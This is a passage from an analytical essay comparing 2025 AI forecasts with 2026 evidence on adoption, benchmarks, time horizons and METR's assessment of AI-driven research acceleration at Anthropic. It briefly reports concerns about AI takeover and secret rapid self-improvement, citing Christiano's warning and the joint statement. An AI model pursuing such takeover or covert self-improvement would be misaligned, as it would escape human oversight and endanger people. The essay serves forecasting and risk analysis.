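Participants in the July 2025 workshop tried to find predictions for the next few years on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Kapoor and Narayanan published on 12 November with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, another author of AI 2027. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything they can, faster and more cheaply.

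| Subject | What both sides accepted | What they still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | A normal technology that spreads fairly gradually | How long this period will last |
| Strong AGI within ten years | Would not be normal at all | Whether it is likely |
| Benchmarks | AI may beat experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | How much this reveals about real work |
| Simple chores | AI may still be unreliable at booking a flight at the end of 2029 | Whether this takes five to ten years to fix or much longer |
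| Alignment, or making AI act as people intend | Unsolved, and nobody should rely on it alone | Whether other safeguards would hold against strong AGI |
| Rapid self-improvement | Dangerous if it happened in secret | Whether it would happen |

They also agreed that AI should not have independent control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres, that outside auditors should evaluate the most advanced models, and that whistleblowers at AI companies should have stronger protection. They agreed, too, that governments should build enough expertise to follow what the companies were doing.

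The agreement was narrower than the list suggests. Much of it concerned the years before strong AGI, and the camps differed widely on how long that period would last. Narayanan and Kapoor thought people would outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. They also doubted that anyone could develop strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the world. But they accepted that their view would have failed if strong AGI arrived within a decade, a test the original essay hadn't stated so plainly.

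Some of the shared predictions soon looked doubtful. Both sides had written that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, but a year later the AI 2027 team's forecasts were hard to reconcile with that. Both had also agreed that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By October 2026, Todd was crediting AI with solving hundreds of open problems. Mathematics may not count as science here, and people may have chosen the problems, but the prediction already needed these qualifications more than two years before 2029.

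Another shared expectation was that AI would mostly remain a tool before strong AGI, unable to operate by itself for long. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the claim in detail. Google had described the work as coming from a single prompt, but the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. The company hadn't released the code or said how many attempts it had made, and the agents might have copied one of the many student operating systems online. Even so, the critics accepted that there was growing evidence that agents could work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Kapoor and Narayanan's theory could accommodate this finding about capability, but the finding contradicts the expectation they had signed on to six months earlier.

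### What the 2026 data show

According to the joint statement, both camps expected AI to spread gradually before strong AGI, so slow adoption in 2026 doesn't favour either view. Adoption figures can still show whether Narayanan and Kapoor were describing the present accurately.

Figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok gave in August 2026 show the share of American firms using AI rising from about 18% to 22% in eight months, on the same Census Bureau question. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of using a technology grow by a constant factor:

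p / (1 − p) = (p₀ / (1 − p₀)) × k^n

Here p₀ is the starting share, p is the share after n periods, and k is the factor by which the odds grow each period. The odds went from 18/82 to 22/78, so k is about 1.28 for each eight months. At that rate, half of firms would be using AI after another three years and four months, and 90% after about nine years. This curve is based on only two readings, and rounding alone could put the halfway point anywhere from about two and a half to four and a half years away. But if AI takes roughly a decade just to come into use at most firms, that is consistent with the view that its full effects take even longer.

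Most firms that had adopted AI used it for only a few things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, and two-thirds used it mainly to help people with their tasks. Counting firms equally understates AI's reach because large firms adopted it sooner. The 18% employed 32% of workers, and 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services used AI.

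Individuals adopted AI much faster than firms. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans said they used generative AI in May 2026, compared with the 40% that Narayanan and Kapoor quoted for August 2024. The surveys may not be fully comparable. The gap between 62% of people and 22% of firms fits the AI Futures Project's account of doctors who use ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals. It also fits the essay's account, in which individuals pick up a tool early and organisations take years to change.

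Whether AI adoption counts as fast depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concluded that people were adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, and noted that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to that comparison in their guide because anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT, whereas Netflix had required a subscription and early social networks were of little use until one's friends joined. They added that a year later ChatGPT had apparently only doubled to 200 million users. In November 2026, the Substack writer leevinsel's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* called generative AI adoption so normal that it was boring.

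Revenue is harder for them to dismiss than user numbers, because people seldom keep paying for something they don't use. Wiblin estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for combined revenue of more than $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. That is extraordinarily fast growth for two companies, although the total is well under 1% of world economic output. The revenue is strong evidence that some customers adopted AI quickly, but much weaker evidence that they reorganised their work around it.

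Larger economic effects were still hard to find. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in which AI raised marketing output by half, software development productivity by 26% and customer support productivity by 14% or 15%. The gains were smaller on tasks that need deeper reasoning. A third of organisations expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year, but large job losses hadn't yet appeared in overall employment data. The productivity studies measure how useful AI is to the people who use it, while the employment data also depend on how widely it has spread.

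The gap between an AI that can do a task and a finished product is clearest in programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The increase in coding activity shows that AI could do useful coding and that programmers had adopted it, so something other than weak models or slow adoption must have held back releases.

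A simple model gives an idea of how much. Suppose coding used to take up a fraction f of the work needed for a release, AI makes that part s times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then rises by a factor of

R = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

A 180% increase makes s 2.8 and 30% more releases makes R 1.3, so f is about 36%. Even if coding took no time, releases would increase by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and fix what went wrong. The result is rough, partly because 180% was the highest of the study's estimates and partly because more code may mean longer programs instead of faster work.

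Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted this kind of bottleneck, and Wiblin had raised the same doubt about AI companies. But the calculation holds the rest of the work constant. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to learn that work too, including the research taste needed to choose experiments. If it does, the 56% limit no longer applies. A study of coding tools can't show whether AI will do so.

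## How the 2025 forecasts compare with what followed

In November 2026 it was too early to score the AGI dates that people gave in 2025, since AGI had not arrived and most of the dates were years away. But the forecasts also had implications for 2026, such as how quickly time horizons would grow and how much AI would help with AI research. On most of these, AI moved faster than the people who lengthened their timelines had expected. The most influential evidence, METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, depends on data that outsiders can't see, and figures from inside OpenAI and Google suggest otherwise.

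### The grade for AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the quantitative measures in their scenario had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues repeated the comparison and put the pace at 70% to 90%.

If v is the pace, an event that comes s months after April 2025 in the scenario should come s / v months after April 2025 in reality. The table lists the resulting dates for the scenario's decisive year.

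| Pace | Start of the scenario's 2027 | End of the scenario's 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030, later than every date in the table, partly because he expected slower growth in computing power and staff. Still, he graded the scenario more favorably than his revised forecast would suggest.

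The authors graded their own forecast, and a single overall pace hides a lot of variation between predictions. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. If the internal data discussed below are a fair guide, the scenario also greatly overestimated how long AI could work alone. The grade covers only 2025 and 2026, before most of the scenario's dramatic events. AI takes over the research in 2027, and a good score for the earlier years is weak evidence about whether that will happen.

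### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of results. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, that experts had done better but still underestimated it, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Many of the forecasts came from the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025.

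| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
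| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were above average for the panel, so most of his colleagues did worse. The largest miss was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, although mathematicians may need years to validate the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

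Todd offers two explanations for his mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, and the fast one continued. He also underestimated how quickly a low benchmark score can rise. Suppose a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects two more points every six months will predict 10% after another year and a half, but if the score keeps doubling it will reach 32%.

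Todd's scorecard is good evidence that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress and revenue. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because mathematics and competitive programming have answers that a computer can check, and nobody disputes that AI has improved quickly at such tasks. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He does include a forecast of his own that may prove too high, $225 billion of revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026. He and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far. Not all forecasters underestimated progress, since the volunteers in the AI Digest survey, who had short timelines, were roughly right about 2025.

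As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests expecting something in six to 18 months when a company leader says it will happen in six. The rule works tolerably well for short-range claims. Applying the same factors to Amodei's January 2026 forecast of "1–2 years" gives a range from January 2027 to January 2032, which includes the forecasts of most of the people he disagreed with.

### Time horizons after GPT-5

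The doubling times that forecasters assumed in 2025 are easier to check. GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of about 25 minutes when it came out in August 2025. Eight months later, in April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The table shows the time horizon that each assumed doubling time implies for April, starting from GPT-5.

| Assumed doubling time | Who used it | Predicted 80% horizon |
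|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original long-run estimate | 55 minutes |
| 170 days | Greenblatt, August 2025 | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| 5.5 months | Kokotajlo, before April 2026 | 1 hour 9 minutes |
| 4.5 months | Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025 | 1 hour 26 minutes |

The measured horizon was more than twice the highest of these predictions. It rose from 25 minutes to 3 hours 6 minutes in eight months, doubling about every 84 days. Lifland and Jurkovic's faster curve, which titotal had criticized as implausibly fast, starts at 15 minutes in March 2025 and reaches only about 2 hours 20 minutes by April 2026.

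A large part of the growth came from one model, Mythos, so this doesn't show that the curve was right. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at 1 hour 3 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every four and a half months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, as Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed. Mythos then added more than one and a half doublings in about two months.

Given METR's usual margin of error, Mythos's true horizon could have been half METR's estimate, which would almost exactly match the horizon projected from a 4.5-month doubling time. METR also changed its tasks between testing GPT-5 and Mythos, so the two figures are not quite comparable. If GPT-5's horizon would have been a third longer on the new tasks, the doubling time becomes 98 days, which is still very fast.

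The 50% horizons are even less reliable. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, with an upper limit above 20 hours. METR attributed the high upper limit to noise from having too little data. METR first put Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes and later at about 12 hours. Mythos was at or beyond METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement. The 50% horizons are therefore a poor way to tell whether the trend continued through the summer of 2026.

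Even so, Greenblatt's August 2025 forecast needs to move earlier. He expected AI to manage month-long tasks, at 80% success, around August 2029. Reaching that length from 3 hours 6 minutes takes another 5.7 doublings. AI would get there in December 2028 at his own rate of 170 days per doubling, or in August 2027 at 84 days.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Time horizons measure what AI can do on METR's tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined directly whether AI was speeding up AI research. According to Mother Jones, four METR researchers worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic improvements, staff numbers, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews. It withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

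METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models in the data, the latest of which finished training in September or October. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 that excluded such models.

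The result is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers. However, METR thought it might be underestimating the acceleration if some growth rates had risen again recently.

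METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is harder still to assess. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025 but couldn't explain why it had lasted. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped them with their research and did little of it alone. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

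The rest of the reasoning is secret because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and identify which findings depended on the redacted evidence. It admitted that the public would have to trust its judgement far more than was ideal. Researchers at both organizations were also unsure how to fit the hidden evidence together, and the METR team disagreed among themselves.

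Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and added that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping. Both of his reasons are plausible, but the redactions mean that the most consequential estimate in the debate depends on the word of a company that was about to sell shares and of a small nonprofit that relies on that company for access.

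METR's record offers some reassurance about its independence. It takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the companion to the November assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which is roughly the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress. Brinsa (2026) explains the disagreement in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was not yet speeding up research "by a factor of 2", but in the private version of its report it gave a central estimate just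 below 2 and called exceeding 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

METR's independence has limits, however. Mother Jones reported that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and that METR now requires anyone in this position to withdraw. METR has also acknowledged that some staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

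### What a doubling would require

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI really doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

AI improves partly because companies train it with more computing power and partly because they find better methods. Suppose computing power normally supplies a share c of the progress, and keeps growing at its usual rate. For total progress to go a times as fast, progress in methods must go k times as fast:

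k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

If a is 2 and c is between a third and a half, k is 2.5 to 3, which matches Cotra's range. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, with research output growing with the square root of each, labour has to speed up by a factor of k². Cotra allowed for some uncertainty in k and got a factor of about four to nine, which she raised to roughly ten to account for diminishing returns.

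Her result is close to the 12 that staff reported, but this is weak confirmation, given METR's view of the polls. Her result also depends heavily on the starting figure. With c at a half, METR's low estimate of 1.3 requires researchers to work only 2.6 times as fast, before any allowance for diminishing returns, while the high estimate of 3 requires them to work 25 times as fast. METR's published evidence isn't enough to reliably distinguish between these cases.

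Cotra warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR had seen no bottleneck in ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

### How Mowshowitz and Christiano responded

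Zvi Mowshowitz was less surprised by the report than by the reaction to it. He wrote that he made only minor changes to his forecasts because he had already made the major ones. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x that year.

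He conceded that people who had doubted the acceleration could reasonably have argued, with only public models to go on, that Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

Zvi did not go as far as the AI Futures Project's new forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. But he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed down. He argued that a plan is bad if it needs more time than this, or if it fails when AI takes longer. He distrusted anyone who treated 2027 as settled, because small differences in an exponential's growth rate make large differences in when it reaches a given point.

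Paul Christiano was more alarmed. By November he was on OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself, he told an audience there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Zvi reports that Christiano also thought an AI takeover was possible within six to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

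Christiano was describing a possibility rather than giving a median, so it would be wrong to record his AGI date as mid-2027. Mother Jones called such early dates an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom thought the extreme risks were more likely a few years away. It also mentioned that Christiano and Cotra are married, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if two strangers had reached the same view separately.

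### Naam's evidence from OpenAI and Google

Naam made the strongest case against the shorter timelines in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. OpenAI had published monthly success rates, by task length, for tasks its researchers gave to AI from January to July 2026, and it extended the series in November. Google published similar figures for a single period when it announced its Gemini Argon model. Naam used both sets of figures to estimate an 80% time horizon for real work of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

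He compared these with what the benchmarks imply. METR's 80% horizon has roughly doubled with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a model's score can be used to predict its horizon. The prediction was 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. He found that the AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high because it had AI completing, by late 2026, tasks that take people months.

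Part of this gap was already known, since an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster than the newcomers whose work METR times. Allowing for the full factor of ten would still leave Naam with a three- or fourfold gap. He credited both METR and AI 2027 with warning that results on real work would look worse than results on the benchmark.

Lifland's ten-year requirement in his April 2025 forecast already allowed for a 20-fold gap. Naam's figures imply a gap about twice as large, which adds about four months at the recent pace of doubling. The figures are a bigger problem for Kokotajlo, who by April 2026 required a horizon of only one working year. In August the project largely replaced time horizons with coding uplift, so a gap of constant size would no longer affect its dates much.

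But Naam also found that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% rose much more slowly than either the benchmarks or AI 2027 implied. If this continues, a fixed correction will not make the forecasts accurate. As AI improves, researchers probably give it harder work of the same length, which holds down its success rate even though it is becoming more capable. This may explain the growing gap, because METR's tasks don't change in this way. Four months is also a short period, and it includes the weeks in which OpenAI paused some of its training. The discrepancy is serious, but Naam could not determine from his data how much of it comes from the choice of tasks.

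OpenAI's November figures also bear on METR's estimate. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. Many OpenAI employees were using AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day, so low use is unlikely to explain the result. If AI had doubled the rate of progress at Anthropic, one would expect a larger effect at OpenAI. Anthropic may have had better models or used them better, or some of its acceleration may have come from catching up with its rivals, as Naam suspected. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other companies, would fit Naam's explanation.

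Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding needn't contradict METR, which had ruled out only faster growth in training compute. Companies can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

### Reasonable and accurate are different questions

A sensible revision can still make a forecast less accurate, so it matters what forecasters could have known in late 2025. The evidence then did not suggest AI was stalling. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the 50% time horizon had risen from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. That is a doubling about every four months. They thought AI was more likely to keep improving than to plateau.

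The same trend could also justify longer timelines for anyone who had started with very short ones. In May 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that METR's data showed little about AGI except that the most aggressive forecasts were probably wrong. Greenblatt's August revision used similar reasoning and seems reasonable even in hindsight.

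The autumn's data also supported caution. Opus 4.5 had twice GPT-5's 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, almost the same as GPT-5's. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt all based their calculations on the 80% horizon, which had barely risen in more than three months. It grew about sevenfold by April, which they could hardly have foreseen.

After METR's July trial, Lifland also had good reason to assume less early help from AI in his December model. In 2026, METR wrote that a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power. Even METR, which was unusually well placed to know, did not expect the acceleration.

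The lengthened forecasts have been inaccurate so far. Time horizons grew faster than Greenblatt or Kokotajlo assumed, and if METR is right, AI's contribution to research far exceeded what the AI Futures Project thought likely. Wiblin's suggestion in January that progress in 2026 might be slower than in 2025 looked wrong within months. Kokotajlo was right in November 2025 that events were running behind his scenario, but they were not as far behind as his new dates implied.

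None of this settles whether the AGI dates are right, and even when those dates arrive, the outcomes will be only limited evidence of whether the revisions were sound. A common way to score a probability is to square its difference from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Greenblatt's probability for full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 fell from 25% in January to 15% in August 2025. The January forecast will score 0.56 if this happens by then and 0.06 if it doesn't, while the August forecast will score 0.72 or 0.02. By this measure, his revision was an improvement if the chance, given what anyone could know in August 2025, was below 20%.
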